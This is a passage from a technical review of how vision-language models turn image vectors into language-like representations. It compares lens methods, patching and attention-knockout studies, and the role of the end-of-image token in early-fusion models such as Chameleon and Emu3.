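Lee and colleagues report the cosine between the two average vectors. Serra and colleagues report a median over individual cosines, which is closer to the average pairwise cosine. The average pairwise cosine equals the cosine between the average vectors multiplied by both of their lengths. An average of unit vectors is shorter than one unless they all point the same way, so multiplying by these lengths gives a smaller number. If both averages had length 0.7, a cosine of 0.91 between them would correspond to an average pairwise cosine of about 0.45. GLM-5.2 and LLaVA-OneVision could therefore be equally mixed.

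Averaging keeps only what a group of vectors shares and removes the differences between them. When Lee and colleagues plotted individual vectors along the directions in which they vary most, the image and text vectors at layer 77 had begun to overlap but were still largely separable. The cosine curve is also based on only 18 photographs.

This measurement is useful because the language model is frozen. Its layers were trained only on text, so image vectors can move towards text vectors without the language model being fine-tuned on images. The image vectors also start out unlike word embeddings. Lee and colleagues compared each projected vector with every row of the embedding table, and the highest cosine similarity averaged 0.059, against 0.057 for random vectors. Identifying the concepts those early vectors already contain is a separate problem that requires methods for reading them.

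### When image vectors change in adapter-based models

The cosine could rise because the image vectors move, the text vectors move, or both. Studies of adapter-based models disagree about when the image vectors change.

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, argue that the change comes late. They worked with PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, two families of adapter-based model, on 100 to 200 samples, and compared each image vector with itself one layer later:

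$$\cos(x_i^l, x_i^{l+1})$$

In PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, this value stayed high through layer 10 and then declined to about 0.91 between layers 14 and 15. Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that early layers mostly process text and that late layers retrieve information from nearly unchanged image vectors. *Process-then-Retrieve*, an abstract that appears to describe an earlier version of the study, makes the same claim.

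This cosine doesn't measure the gap between image and text, since it only compares a vector at one layer with the same vector at the next. It is also a weak test of stability, because each layer adds to a running sum and neighbouring layers will usually look alike. Suppose the cosine were 0.98 at each of ten steps, a turn of about 11 degrees per step. If the turns went in unrelated directions, the cosine between the first and last vectors would be about 0.82, and if they all went the same way, the vector would end up more than 90 degrees from where it started.

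Shanbhag and colleagues also ran an intervention on PaliGemma-3B, in which they copied the image vectors from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17. They measured the effect on the output by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence averaged 0.20 for image vectors and 34.23 when they did the same to text vectors. They found the same contrast in larger PaliGemma2 and smaller Qwen2-VL models.

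The comparison with text is unfair because the text positions include the final one, from which the model produces its next word. Overwriting that position with an early-layer vector directly erases the answer. The low figure for image vectors could mean either that they hardly changed between layers 4 and 15, or that the information needed for the answer had already moved to the text positions, in which case overwriting the image vectors would do no harm however much they had changed.

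Results from other adapter-based models support the second explanation. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, InternVL2-8B and the 4-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, a successor to the model in the table above. They copied the image vectors from one layer to a later one, skipping the layers between, and blocked text positions from attending to the image in the skipped layers. Their scale runs from 0, the score with the image removed from all layers, to 1, the score of the intact model.

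When Palacios and colleagues skipped the first six layers, all three models stayed above 0.9 on average over six benchmarks. When they skipped five layers at a time, the largest losses came around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5, layer 12 in InternVL2 and layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Skipping layers near the end, where Shanbhag and colleagues wrote their vectors, had no effect. Shanbhag and colleagues' own results fit this pattern, since early image vectors written into PaliGemma-3B's middle layers produced a divergence of 0.89, more than four times the effect in the late layers.

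LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 provides the most direct evidence that image vectors change in useful ways well before the final layers. Between layers 6 and 12 of its 36, blocking text positions from attending to the image did not hurt performance, but skipping those layers for the image vectors hurt it a lot. Those layers must have changed the image vectors in a way that later layers used. PaliGemma may still differ, because its image positions can attend to the text after them, which the causal mask in the LLaVA models prevents. Running the layer-skipping test on PaliGemma would show whether the two studies really conflict.

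Shanbhag and colleagues also report that text receives much more attention than the image in most layers, but they compare average attention per position. PaliGemma-3B has 1,024 image positions, so at an average weight of 0.0005, which is within the range they report, the image would receive about half of all attention.

Palacios and colleagues place the alignment of images with text in the middle layers too, using a measure taken at the last position of the prompt. They asked each question twice, once with the image and once with a caption in its place. For each of $N$ questions they found its nearest neighbour among the image versions, looked up that neighbour's rank $r_i$ among the caption versions, and computed

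$$\Delta_{\text{img} \to \text{text}} = \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_i r_i$$

The result is near 0 if the two versions have the same neighbours and near 1 if they are unrelated. Alignment was strongest at about layers 6 to 13 in LLaVA-1.5, 8 to 13 in InternVL2 and 16 to 22 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. This measures the image information that has reached the end of the question, without using the image positions themselves. In principle, Chameleon could score well on this measure even with its image and text vectors at right angles throughout. Palacios and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the study of Chameleon and Emu3, leave models like Chameleon to future work.

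Another group reports that image positions lose their information early. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, averaged all image vectors and all question vectors at each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. They then estimated how much each average reveals about the answer $Y$, and split the total into four parts:

$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

$R$ is the information in both averages, $U_V$ is only in the image average, $U_L$ is only in the question average, and $S$ appears only when the two are combined. In LLaVA-1.5, $U_V$ peaked at layer 0 or 1 on all six tasks and then declined. $U_L$ rose steeply from about layer 19 and made up roughly 82% of the total at the end.

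The amounts cannot be right. On one task the four parts add up to 32 bits. Information about an answer cannot exceed the uncertainty in the answer, so the task would need more than four billion equally likely answers. The abstract also reports $S$ as below 2%, but the final-layer figures for LLaVA-1.5 range from 2.5% to 11%, depending on the task. The rise and fall across layers might still appear with a better estimator, since it was nearly the same in both models.

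Even so, the decline in $U_V$ is weak evidence that image positions lose their information. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 of them, and if a question is about the colour of one small object, averaging them all dilutes the few vectors that hold the answer. Serra and colleagues measured each position separately in LLaVA-OneVision and found that the animal's class stayed readable through the late layers.

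## Reading what an image position represents

Neighbourhood overlap can show that a vector carries the class of the animal in a photograph, but it doesn't put that content into words. Researchers do this with a lens, a fixed calculation that turns an internal vector into a ranked list of vocabulary entries. Several lenses exist, and they seem to give different results for how early an adapter-based model's image positions hold recognisable concepts.

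### The logit lens

The logit lens treats an intermediate vector as if it were the final one. A researcher takes the vector $x_i^l$ at image position $i$ and layer $l$, applies the model's last normalisation step, and multiplies the result by the output matrix $W_U$:

$$s = W_U \, \text{norm}(x_i^l)$$

Each number in $s$ is the score of one vocabulary entry, and the highest-scoring entries are the reading. The method needs no training.

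Lee and colleagues applied it to GLM-5.2 with a picture of a dog on grass, comparing only the scores for "dog" and "grass" at each patch. In the early layers "grass" scored higher across the whole picture, and "dog" began to score higher on the dog's own patches only in the middle layers. They cite *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2025) for the same middle-layer pattern in LLaVA. The language model appears to receive surface features and build the concept "dog" over many layers.

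The pattern could also come from the lens. A layer may store a concept along any direction that later layers can use, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains, and only the last layers have to match $W_U$. Suppose layer 10 stores "dog" along direction $a$, and later layers turn $a$ into $b$, the direction that $W_U$ scores as "dog". The logit lens applies $W_U$ directly to layer 10, so it measures $b$ and misses the concept stored along $a$.

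Readings from earlier layers can also favour a word regardless of the picture. Lee and colleagues found that in photographs of cats without dogs, "dog" outscored "cat" on the cat's patches until about layer 45 of 78.

A third difficulty is that the output matrix exists to predict the next token. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested a model on pictures of printed words. At an image position where their own method returned "couch", the logit lens returned "potato". The language model in that test was frozen, so it still predicted how a phrase would continue, and "potato" was a prediction of what comes after "couch".

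### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens corrects for the layers that the logit lens skips. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it on Anthropic's Claude models. They asked how a small change to the vector at layer $l$ and position $t$ would change the final vector at the same position and at every later position $t'$. They then averaged the answer over positions and over 1,000 text prompts:

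$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\, t' \ge t,\, \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{\text{final}}}{\partial x_t^l}\right]$$

The result is one matrix per layer, which carries directions at layer $l$ to their average counterparts at the end of the model. In the example above, it would carry $a$ to $b$. The reading is then

$$s = W_U \, \text{norm}(J_l \, x_i^l)$$

Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens.

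Lee and colleagues used a version of the Jacobian lens averaged over 23 images, again comparing the scores of two words. "Dog" scored higher on the dog's patches from layer 12, while "grass" still scored higher on 70–90% of the grass patches. They had identified grass by its colour, so they ran a stricter control on six photographs of dogs and six of cats with hand-drawn object outlines. They measured how often "dog" outscored "cat" on dogs, minus how often it did so on cats. The Jacobian lens distinguished dogs from cats from the first layer onwards. The logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50, and its difference between dogs and cats fell to zero near layer 25.

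Lee and colleagues conclude that the encoder and projector already supply the concepts, and that the language model mostly translates them into its own vocabulary. As further evidence, they report that a linear probe (a simple classifier) separates object patches from background patches with an AUC of 0.96, using only the projector's output. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random object patch above a random background patch, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Probing any of the language model's 78 layers instead raised the AUC by at most 0.03.

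The probe result is weaker support than it looks. A score of 0.96 leaves only 0.04 to gain, so later layers could hardly have added more than they did. A probe could also separate object from background by texture or sharpness, without identifying the object. Lee and colleagues don't describe how they trained the probe or on how many images.

The lens also can't fully distinguish a finished concept from the features used to infer it, which is the distinction Lee and colleagues wanted to draw. The Jacobian includes the effect of all the later layers, so a reading of "dog" at layer 12 means that those layers tend to turn this vector into "dog". A vector that encoded only brown fur would give the same reading if later layers usually treat brown fur as evidence of a dog.

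They did test whether the directions affect the model's answers. At the image positions on a dog, they added the lens direction for "cat", scaled to a fifth of the vectors' average length. The score for "cat" overtook "dog" in 22 to 24 of 24 trials, and the model still gave the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12. Adding random directions, the row for "cat" in $W_U$, or the average difference between cat and dog vectors instead changed the outcome in at most one trial in 24. This is good evidence that the language model uses the lens directions. It doesn't remove the doubt about brown fur, because the lens direction is constructed to raise the score for "cat", whatever it encodes.

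The early reading did not appear in smaller models either. Lee and colleagues joined the same encoder to Qwen3 language models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the 8B and 14B models, the Jacobian lens separated dogs from cats only weakly, and less well in deeper layers. In the 4B model, it worked only in the last layers. Steering changed at most one answer in 12. These models differ from GLM-5.2 in family and in part of their training as well as in size, so the cause is unknown. The encoder, which came from an existing vision-language model, Kimi K2.6, may also matter. Unlike LLaVA's projector, Lee and colleagues' projector was initialized from Kimi's, so the vision side had already been fitted to a language model.

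### What a first-order reading can miss

A derivative describes a small change, and the vectors at image positions aren't small changes. Suppose the model's tendency to say "dog" depends on the amount of dog evidence $e$ through a smooth step,

$$f(e) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-k(e - c))}$$

where $c$ is the threshold and $k$ the steepness. The slope is $k f (1 - f)$. When the evidence is far above the threshold, $f$ is close to 1 and the slope is close to zero, so an unmistakable dog contributes almost nothing to the average Jacobian. Images near the threshold contribute nearly all of it, and among 23 images there may be few of those. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) describes this very behaviour in language models that read image vectors, a nonlinearity like a smoothed step, and finds that it makes Jacobian estimates noisy.

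The lens can also miss concepts that depend on a combination of features. If later layers respond to the product of two features, the derivative with respect to one is the value of the other. If the second feature averages to zero across the images, so does the derivative, and the lens misses the concept.

The vocabulary also limits what can be read, since each direction corresponds to a single token. A guide dog can appear only as "guide" and "dog", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. Even simple words can be split into several tokens. In Qwen3-VL's vocabulary, "bicycle" is one token after a space but splits into "b" and "icycle" without one.

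The lens is least tested in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found the readings noisy and mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they don't know whether this reflects the model or the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, puts the most informative range at 38–92% of that model's depth. Layer 12 of 78 is at 15% depth. Part of the gap may be due to differences in test difficulty. Gurnee and colleagues ranked the whole vocabulary, whereas a meaningless vector would choose correctly between "dog" and "grass" half the time.

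Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, ranked the whole vocabulary at image positions. They used Qwen3-VL-8B and 128 photographs of 32 kinds of object, with no question in the prompt. Applied directly, the lens gave "photo", "image" and formatting marks for almost every picture. They traced this to a component that all images share and subtracted the average vector $\mu_l$ of other photographs before reading:

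$$s = W_U \, \text{norm}(J_l (x^l - \mu_l))$$

Here $x^l$ is the average over all image positions. After the subtraction, object names rose towards the top.

Huang and Wang also extended the lens back into the vision encoder. Object names became easier to read towards the encoder's end and stayed so through the projector. They became harder to read at the start of the language model, then easier to read in its later layers than they had been in the encoder. Their readability before the language model begins supports Lee and colleagues. The later drop could mean that the language model's first layers move the concepts into a form the lens reads poorly. It could also come from a difference in how the lenses were fitted. Huang and Wang fitted the encoder and projector lenses on image patches alone, but in the language model they gave equal weight to image positions, text positions and formatting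 tokens, so only a third of that lens reflects how the model treats images. Refitting it on image positions alone would show how much of the drop remains.

### Matching image vectors to text vectors

Two other studies avoid the output matrix and compare image vectors with the language model's own representations of text.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a short description. The team froze CLIP and the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma-2-2b-it and trained only a linear projector between them. Because Gemma's weights never changed, the team could use dictionaries that Google had already trained on Gemma's text activations, one for each layer.

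Venhoff and colleagues took three measurements at the image positions. The first was the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between a vector and its reconstruction, and the second was the fraction of features in use. For the third, they took the three strongest features in each image, after removing those that respond to almost anything, and asked GPT-4o whether any of the features' descriptions matched something in the picture. All three measurements settled at around layer 18 of 26. They conclude that image vectors are misaligned with the language model's features before that point.

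To build LatentLens, Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million image captions through the language model and stored the vectors of their words at eight layers, up to 20 per vocabulary entry. To read an image vector, they find the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it and return their words with the sentences they came from. For a patch of a church tower, the method returned "clocks" from the phrase "large tower with clocks".

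Krojer and colleagues tested 15 vision-language models, nine of which they built from frozen encoders and frozen language models. They counted an image vector as interpretable if GPT-5 judged that any of the five words fitted the patch, either directly, by association or by naming something elsewhere in the picture. Averaged over models and layers, 68% of image vectors were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with comparison to the input embedding table and 24% with the logit lens. In most of the models they built, the LatentLens figure was between 60% and 85% at every layer, including the input. A tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer to the logit lens, did not improve the results.

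The gap between 68% and 24% probably overstates the advantage of comparing with words in context. Every candidate in LatentLens comes from a description of a photograph, while the logit lens's candidates include word fragments, punctuation and words from other languages. A word such as "building" or "tree" will also often fit some part of a picture by chance. Showing the judge the words for one picture next to a different picture would give a fair baseline. Krojer and colleagues also did not test whether these readings affect the model's answers.

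### Whether the early-layer results conflict

Venhoff and colleagues find that image vectors fit poorly with the early layers' representations, while Krojer and colleagues find them interpretable from the input onwards. Both can be right, because Venhoff and colleagues used a dictionary from the same layer as each image vector, whereas Krojer and colleagues' method, LatentLens, searches text vectors from every stored layer. They found that in a model joining SigLIP to the language model OLMo, image vectors at the input mostly matched text vectors from layer 8. With SigLIP and Qwen2, the best matches came from layer 16, whatever the layer of the image vector.

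The projector therefore seems to produce vectors that resemble the model's middle-layer representations of text. A dictionary trained on layer 1 would fit them badly, since text at layer 1 is still close to single words. This agrees with the finding that GLM-5.2's projected vectors resembled no individual word embedding. Applying Gemma's layer 18 dictionary to its layer 1 image vectors would be an easy test of this explanation. If the descriptions already match the picture, the concept was present at layer 1 in a format that the early dictionaries lacked.

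Differences between the models may also explain some of the disagreement. Gemma-2-2b-it is small, and the Jacobian lens gave no clear early reading in the small Qwen3 models either. Nobody has run all these methods on one model, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of method. For adapter-based models comparable to LLaVA-1.5, a late reading from the logit lens is poor evidence that the concept formed late. LatentLens gives a better first description at early image positions, and the Jacobian lens adds directions that researchers can use in interventions.

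### Image codes in the output vocabulary

All the readings of image positions so far come from adapter-based models. Krojer and colleagues leave natively multimodal models to future work. The training objective of an early-fusion model implies a further obstacle, which still needs experimental confirmation.

Chameleon was trained to predict the next image code at image positions, so the logit lens should return image codes there in the late layers. A single code carries little information about the object in the image. At the last image position, the next token is always [EOI], so the lens should return [EOI] for every photograph.

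An obvious remedy is to ignore the codes and rank only the text entries. Training gives that ranking little meaning, however. For the usual next-token loss $L$, the gradient on the score $s_w$ of entry $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_w} = p_w - \mathbb{1}[w = \text{next token}]$$

where $p_w$ is the probability the model gives to $w$. Once the model has learned that a code comes next, every word has a probability near zero at that position. The gradient on its score is then near zero as well, and almost nothing in training decides whether "dog" should rank above "Tuesday". Useful rankings could still arise as a by-product of what the model learned at text positions, but they would need checking against pictures with known contents.

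The Jacobian lens has the same problem in its usual form, which averages over all later positions. For an early patch in Chameleon, about a thousand of those positions hold image codes and perhaps a dozen hold text, so the lens would mostly measure the effect on the next patches. Huang and Wang counted only the effect on text positions, both because Qwen3-VL produces no output at image positions and because image positions would dominate the average. Chameleon does produce output at image positions, but the second reason fully applies to it, so counting only text positions is appropriate there too.

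LatentLens doesn't use the output matrix, but it relies on some text vector being close to the image vector. Chameleon's image and text vectors are nearly at right angles in every layer, so the nearest neighbours may be nearest by chance. Subtracting each modality's average vector first might help, if much of the gap is a shared component like the one Huang and Wang removed. One would also need to compare the similarities with those of random vectors.

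The best place to begin is [EOI]. When a picture comes before text, the token after [EOI] is a word, so the model is already using the output matrix there to predict a word. In Chameleon, that position also encodes the animal's class. Comparing the two Emu3 checkpoints would directly test whether the next-code objective shapes the readings at image positions. If it does, the logit lens should return image codes more strongly in Emu3-Gen, whose final training kept only the loss on those codes, than in Emu3-Chat, whose final training dropped that loss.

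## Tracing how image information reaches the answer

A lens may decode "cheetah" from the vector at [EOI] even when the model's answer depends on other positions. To learn which positions matter, a researcher has to intervene in the computation and measure how the answer changes. The two main methods are attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen positions, and activation patching, which replaces vectors in one run with vectors from another.

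### Attention knockout

In each attention head, position $i$ gives position $j$ a score $s_{ij}$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + M_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik} + M_{ik})}$$

The mask $M_{ij}$ is 0 where position $i$ may attend to position $j$ and $-\infty$ where $j$ comes later in the sequence. A knockout sets $M_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ for additional pairs, for example from every question position to every image position. The attention weights for those pairs become exactly zero, and the softmax rescales the remaining weights so that they sum to 1.

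This rescaling is a side effect of blocking attention. If the blocked positions held a share $w$ of a head's attention, each remaining weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-w)$, or fivefold when $w$ is 0.8. Blocking an attention sink that normally receives most of a head's weight will therefore change the head's behavior even if the sink held no information about the image. Serra and colleagues describe their knockout as zeroing the attention weights, which without rescaling would instead give the head a smaller-norm output.

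When blocking attention to trace image information, it is easy to block the wrong direction. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, CVPR 2025) used this method to study how LLaVA models answer questions. Read literally, its formula stops image positions from attending to the question, which the causal mask already prevents when the image comes first. Anyone who copied the formula would therefore see no change. The paper reports large effects, so its code presumably does what was intended and stops question positions from attending to the image.

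Blocking one layer rarely has much effect, because the same information can cross a layer earlier or later. Zhang and colleagues blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time and moved this window through the model, which locates a transfer only roughly. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, 2026) blocked all layers at once, which tests whether a route matters but not at which depth.

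### Activation patching

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), a different group from LLaVA's developers, used three runs per question in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. The questions came from the POPE benchmark and ask whether a given object is in the picture.

1. In the clean run, they gave the model the real picture and stored the output of each attention and MLP sublayer.
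2. In the altered run, they added enough noise to the image vectors to push accuracy down to chance.
3. In the patched run, they used the noisy input again but restored one component's output to its clean value.

They measured each run by the difference between the scores of the correct and the incorrect answer:

$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{correct}) - \text{logit}(\text{incorrect})$$

The indirect effect of a component is the part of this difference that its clean output brings back, and the total effect is what the noise took away:

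$$\text{IE} = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}, \qquad \text{TE} = \Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the altered run and 1 when one component is restored. Then IE is 2 and TE is 4, so restoring that component recovers half of the drop in $\Delta$ caused by the noise.

Patching also works with two real pictures. A researcher runs the model on picture $x$, whose correct answer is $y$, and inserts vectors from a run on picture $\tilde{x}$, whose answer is $\tilde{y}$. Salazar and colleagues compare the probability of $\tilde{y}$ in three runs. Call it $p_{\text{first}}$ in the ordinary run on $x$, $p_{\text{second}}$ in the ordinary run on $\tilde{x}$, and $p_{\text{patched}}$ in the patched run. Their score is

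$$R = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{first}}}{p_{\text{second}} - p_{\text{first}}}$$

$R$ is 0 if the inserted vectors change nothing and 1 if they make $\tilde{y}$ as likely as it would be with the second picture. The inserted vectors have to override information about the first picture that remains in the rest of the model, whereas a component restored in the noise version has little competing information to override.

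The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. In one test by Salazar and colleagues, the model had to say whether a shape was at the top, bottom, left or right. After patching, $R$ was only 0.08, although the correct direction ranked first among the four allowed words in all 400 cases. The model had answered "center" in 399 of them, which left little probability for any allowed word.

A patch at a given layer can affect only what later layers read from that position. For example, replacing [EOI] before the first layer has no effect because the token starts from the same embedding in every prompt.

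### Altering an image in each design

An altered run is informative only if the model still processes the altered input as an image. In adapter-based models, the easiest change is to add noise to the projected vectors. Liu and colleagues used Gaussian noise with three times the standard deviation of the clean vectors. Adding independent noise of that size multiplies the vectors' standard deviation by about $\sqrt{1 + 3^2} \approx 3.2$ and puts them well outside the range the encoder normally produces.

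Putting the noise into the pixels instead keeps the vectors within what the encoder can output, but the picture is still unlike anything in the training data. When Salazar and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B uniform noise and asked where the shape was, the model's most likely next word was "now" in all 400 cases. The kind of blank picture also affects accuracy. In a test on photographs that used only the patched question vectors to identify an object, accuracy was 82% with noise and 92% with a black picture.

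In *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of the attention and MLP matrices in each layer, at image positions, with their mean over 100 examples. This removes information specific to each image but keeps what images have in common, so it should disturb the heads less than noise does.

The cleanest comparison uses a second real picture that differs from the first in one respect. *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied counting with pairs such as three black dots and five black dots in an otherwise identical layout. Any change in the model must then come from the two extra dots.

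For Chameleon and Emu3, adding noise to the starting vectors or averaging them is a poor choice because it produces vectors outside the fixed set that the transformer saw in training. The simplest alternative is to take all the codes from another real photograph. Replacing only some of the codes keeps each starting vector valid but may create seams between patches, and random codes would not resemble any photograph. In Emu3, the two pictures should also be the same size, since the prompt states the size in words and the size determines the number of codes.

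Small edits to the pixels also work, but the tokenizer may map a slightly changed patch to the same code, in which case the edit never reaches the transformer. Comparing the codes before and after the edit shows which positions changed, a check that LLaVA's continuous vectors do not allow.

### Blocking the end-of-image token

Serra and colleagues applied attention knockout to 2,000 examples from each of three datasets and to the animal photographs from ImageNet. They blocked text positions from attending either to [EOI] or to the image positions before it. The captioning score, CIDEr, compares the model's caption with human ones. The ImageNet score measures neighbourhood overlap for the model's output, so chance is about 0.01. The percentages below are changes from the score without knockout.

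| Model | Text blocked from | VQAv2 | MS-COCO | Flickr30k | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | nothing | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| | [EOI] | 0.25 (−51%) | 0.04 (−92%) | 0.04 (−88%) | 0.01 (−98%) |
| | image positions | 0.40 (−22%) | 0.27 (−44%) | 0.17 (−50%) | 0.47 (+2%) |
| Emu3 | nothing | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| | [EOI] | 0.48 (−16%) | 0.33 (−48%) | 0.13 (−55%) | 0.24 (−31%) |
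| | image positions | 0.42 (−26%) | 0.54 (−14%) | 0.21 (−28%) | 0.30 (−14%) |
| LLaVA-OneVision | nothing | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| | [EOI] | 0.80 (0%) | 0.97 (−1%) | 0.71 (+1%) | 0.45 (−10%) |
| | image positions | 0.00 (−100%) | 0.01 (−99%) | 0.02 (−97%) | 0.05 (−90%) |

Chameleon-7B depends heavily on the end-of-image token, [EOI]. Blocking access to that one position drops its ImageNet performance to chance, while blocking the 1,024 image positions has no effect. The loss on VQAv2 is smaller, probably because a model can answer many of those questions without seeing the image. LLaVA-OneVision shows the reverse pattern, except that blocking [EOI] still lowers its ImageNet performance by 10%.

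Emu3's bottleneck at [EOI] is only partial. Its VQAv2 score falls further when the image positions are blocked (to 0.42) than when [EOI] is blocked (to 0.48). With 2,000 examples, the standard error of each score is at most about 0.011, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Serra and colleagues write that Emu3 loses roughly half its performance across tasks, which fits the captioning scores but not the 16% loss on VQAv2 or the 31% loss on ImageNet. They also write that blocking the image positions does less harm than blocking [EOI] in both models, but it does more harm to Emu3 on VQAv2.

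Each ablation blocks one route for image information to reach the text and leaves the other open. The second covers only positions before [EOI], so text tokens can still attend to [EOI], which can still attend to the whole image. Neither the main results nor the appendix includes a run with both routes blocked.

On MS-COCO, we can estimate the result of blocking both routes at once, because a model without image information should score close to zero. Blocking each route separately lowers Emu3's score by 0.30 and 0.09, a total of 0.39 out of an intact score of 0.63. The remaining 0.24 or so survives either block alone but would presumably be lost under both, so either route can carry that part of the information. In Chameleon-7B, the separate losses add up to 0.65, more than the intact score of 0.48. Either some of what a caption needs depends on both routes, or the blocks do damage beyond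 removing image information.

Further ablations in the appendix suggest that the damage likely occurs at the last image position. Blocking that position alone lowers Chameleon-7B's VQAv2 score to 0.42, nearly as far as blocking all the image positions does. On the two captioning tasks, it causes about 80% of the loss seen when all of them are blocked. The last image position may be a second, smaller gate, or the loss may come only from disrupted heads.

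In Chameleon-34B, blocking [EOI] lowers scores by 98% on both captioning tasks and by 34% on VQAv2. Serra and colleagues give no figures for blocking all the image positions in this model, so we cannot say whether its route through those positions is as weak. Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U resemble LLaVA-OneVision, and blocking [EOI] changes their VQAv2 scores by at most 0.02.

### Replacing the end-of-image token

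Patching [EOI] avoids much of the doubt about damaged heads, because the token stays in place and only its contents change. Serra and colleagues paired 20 kinds of animal, such as hippopotamus with jaguar, and used 100 photographs of each. They ran the model on a photograph of the first animal and replaced the [EOI] vector at one layer with the vector from a photograph of the second, leaving the image positions unchanged. They then compared the probabilities of the two names after "This animal is a".

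The second animal's name became more likely than the first's in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. In LLaVA-OneVision, the patch had no measurable effect. Serra and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of next words with the one that the second photograph produces by itself:

$$\text{similarity} = \sum_v \min(q_v, p_v)$$

Here $q_v$ and $p_v$ are the probabilities of word $v$ in the patched run and in the ordinary run on the second photograph. Identical distributions score 1. The peak was 0.86 in both sizes of Chameleon and 0.70 in Emu3, so patching one vector reproduces most of the second photograph's effect on the next-word probabilities.

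In all three models, the effect rose sharply after about 30% of the layers, which is around layer 10 in Chameleon-7B. Earlier patches probably fail because [EOI] still receives information from the first photograph after the patch. Chameleon-7B's text positions give [EOI] the largest share of their attention to the image in layers 2 to 6, but a patch after layer 10 can change the answer only if the text positions receive the animal's class later than that.

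The test covers only the animal's name, and a hippopotamus and a jaguar differ in almost every way. Checking whether [EOI] also carries the number of animals, or which one is on the left, would require image pairs that differ only in that respect.

### Routes through adapter-based models

Since [EOI] hardly matters in LLaVA-OneVision, image information in LLaVA-OneVision must reach the answer from other positions. It could go directly from the image positions to the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, or it could go through the question positions first. Studies of adapter-based models have found both routes.

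Zhang and colleagues found the longer route in four LLaVA models. They used six types of question from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, with about 920 examples of each, and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, stopping the question positions from attending to the image reduced that probability by about 60% in layers 0 to 4. A second drop occurred around layer 10, of about 21% in four of the six types and less in the other two. Stopping the last position from attending to the question reduced the probability by up to 30%, mainly in the middle layers. Stopping the last position from attending to the image had almost no effect in most types.

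Zhang and colleagues then separated the patches containing the objects named in the question from the rest. The first drop came mostly from blocking the rest of the picture and the second mostly from blocking the named objects. They conclude that the question positions first receive general information about the picture and later the details relevant to the question. Readings at the last position fit this order, with the answer becoming likely in the middle layers, just after those transfers. It appeared first in lower case, and later layers changed it to the capitalised form the model produced.

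The first stage is less certain than the second. Patches outside the named objects usually far outnumber the others, so blocking them removes much more attention. Chowdhury and colleagues instead replaced image activations with averages in some of the same kinds of model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.6. They also averaged the vectors that other positions read from the image, so text attending to the image in a patched layer received nothing specific to the picture from that layer. Accuracy often held up when they patched only the first few or last few layers, but fell when they extended the patching into the middle, around layers 14 to 21 in the Qwen model. Much of the early drop that Zhang and colleagues found may therefore come from losing a contribution that all pictures share. However, the two studies used different measures, and a probability can fall by 60% without changing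 the answer. Running both interventions on the same questions would settle this better.

Salazar and colleagues found that a single model uses both routes, depending on the task. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B and repeated the key tests on larger Qwen3-VL models, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5. The tasks were to name an object, to say where it is relative to another object, and to say where it is in the picture. In the patching test, they replaced the vectors at all the question positions, in every layer, with those from a run on a second picture. If the answer then matched the second picture, the model was reading the question positions, and if it still matched the first, the model was reading the image positions.

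| Task in Qwen3-VL-4B | Answers that follow the patched question positions | Accuracy change, last position blocked from image | Accuracy change, question blocked from image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming, drawn shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naming, natural images | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relative position, drawn shapes | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relative position, natural images | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
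| Position in picture, drawn shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Position in picture, natural images | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

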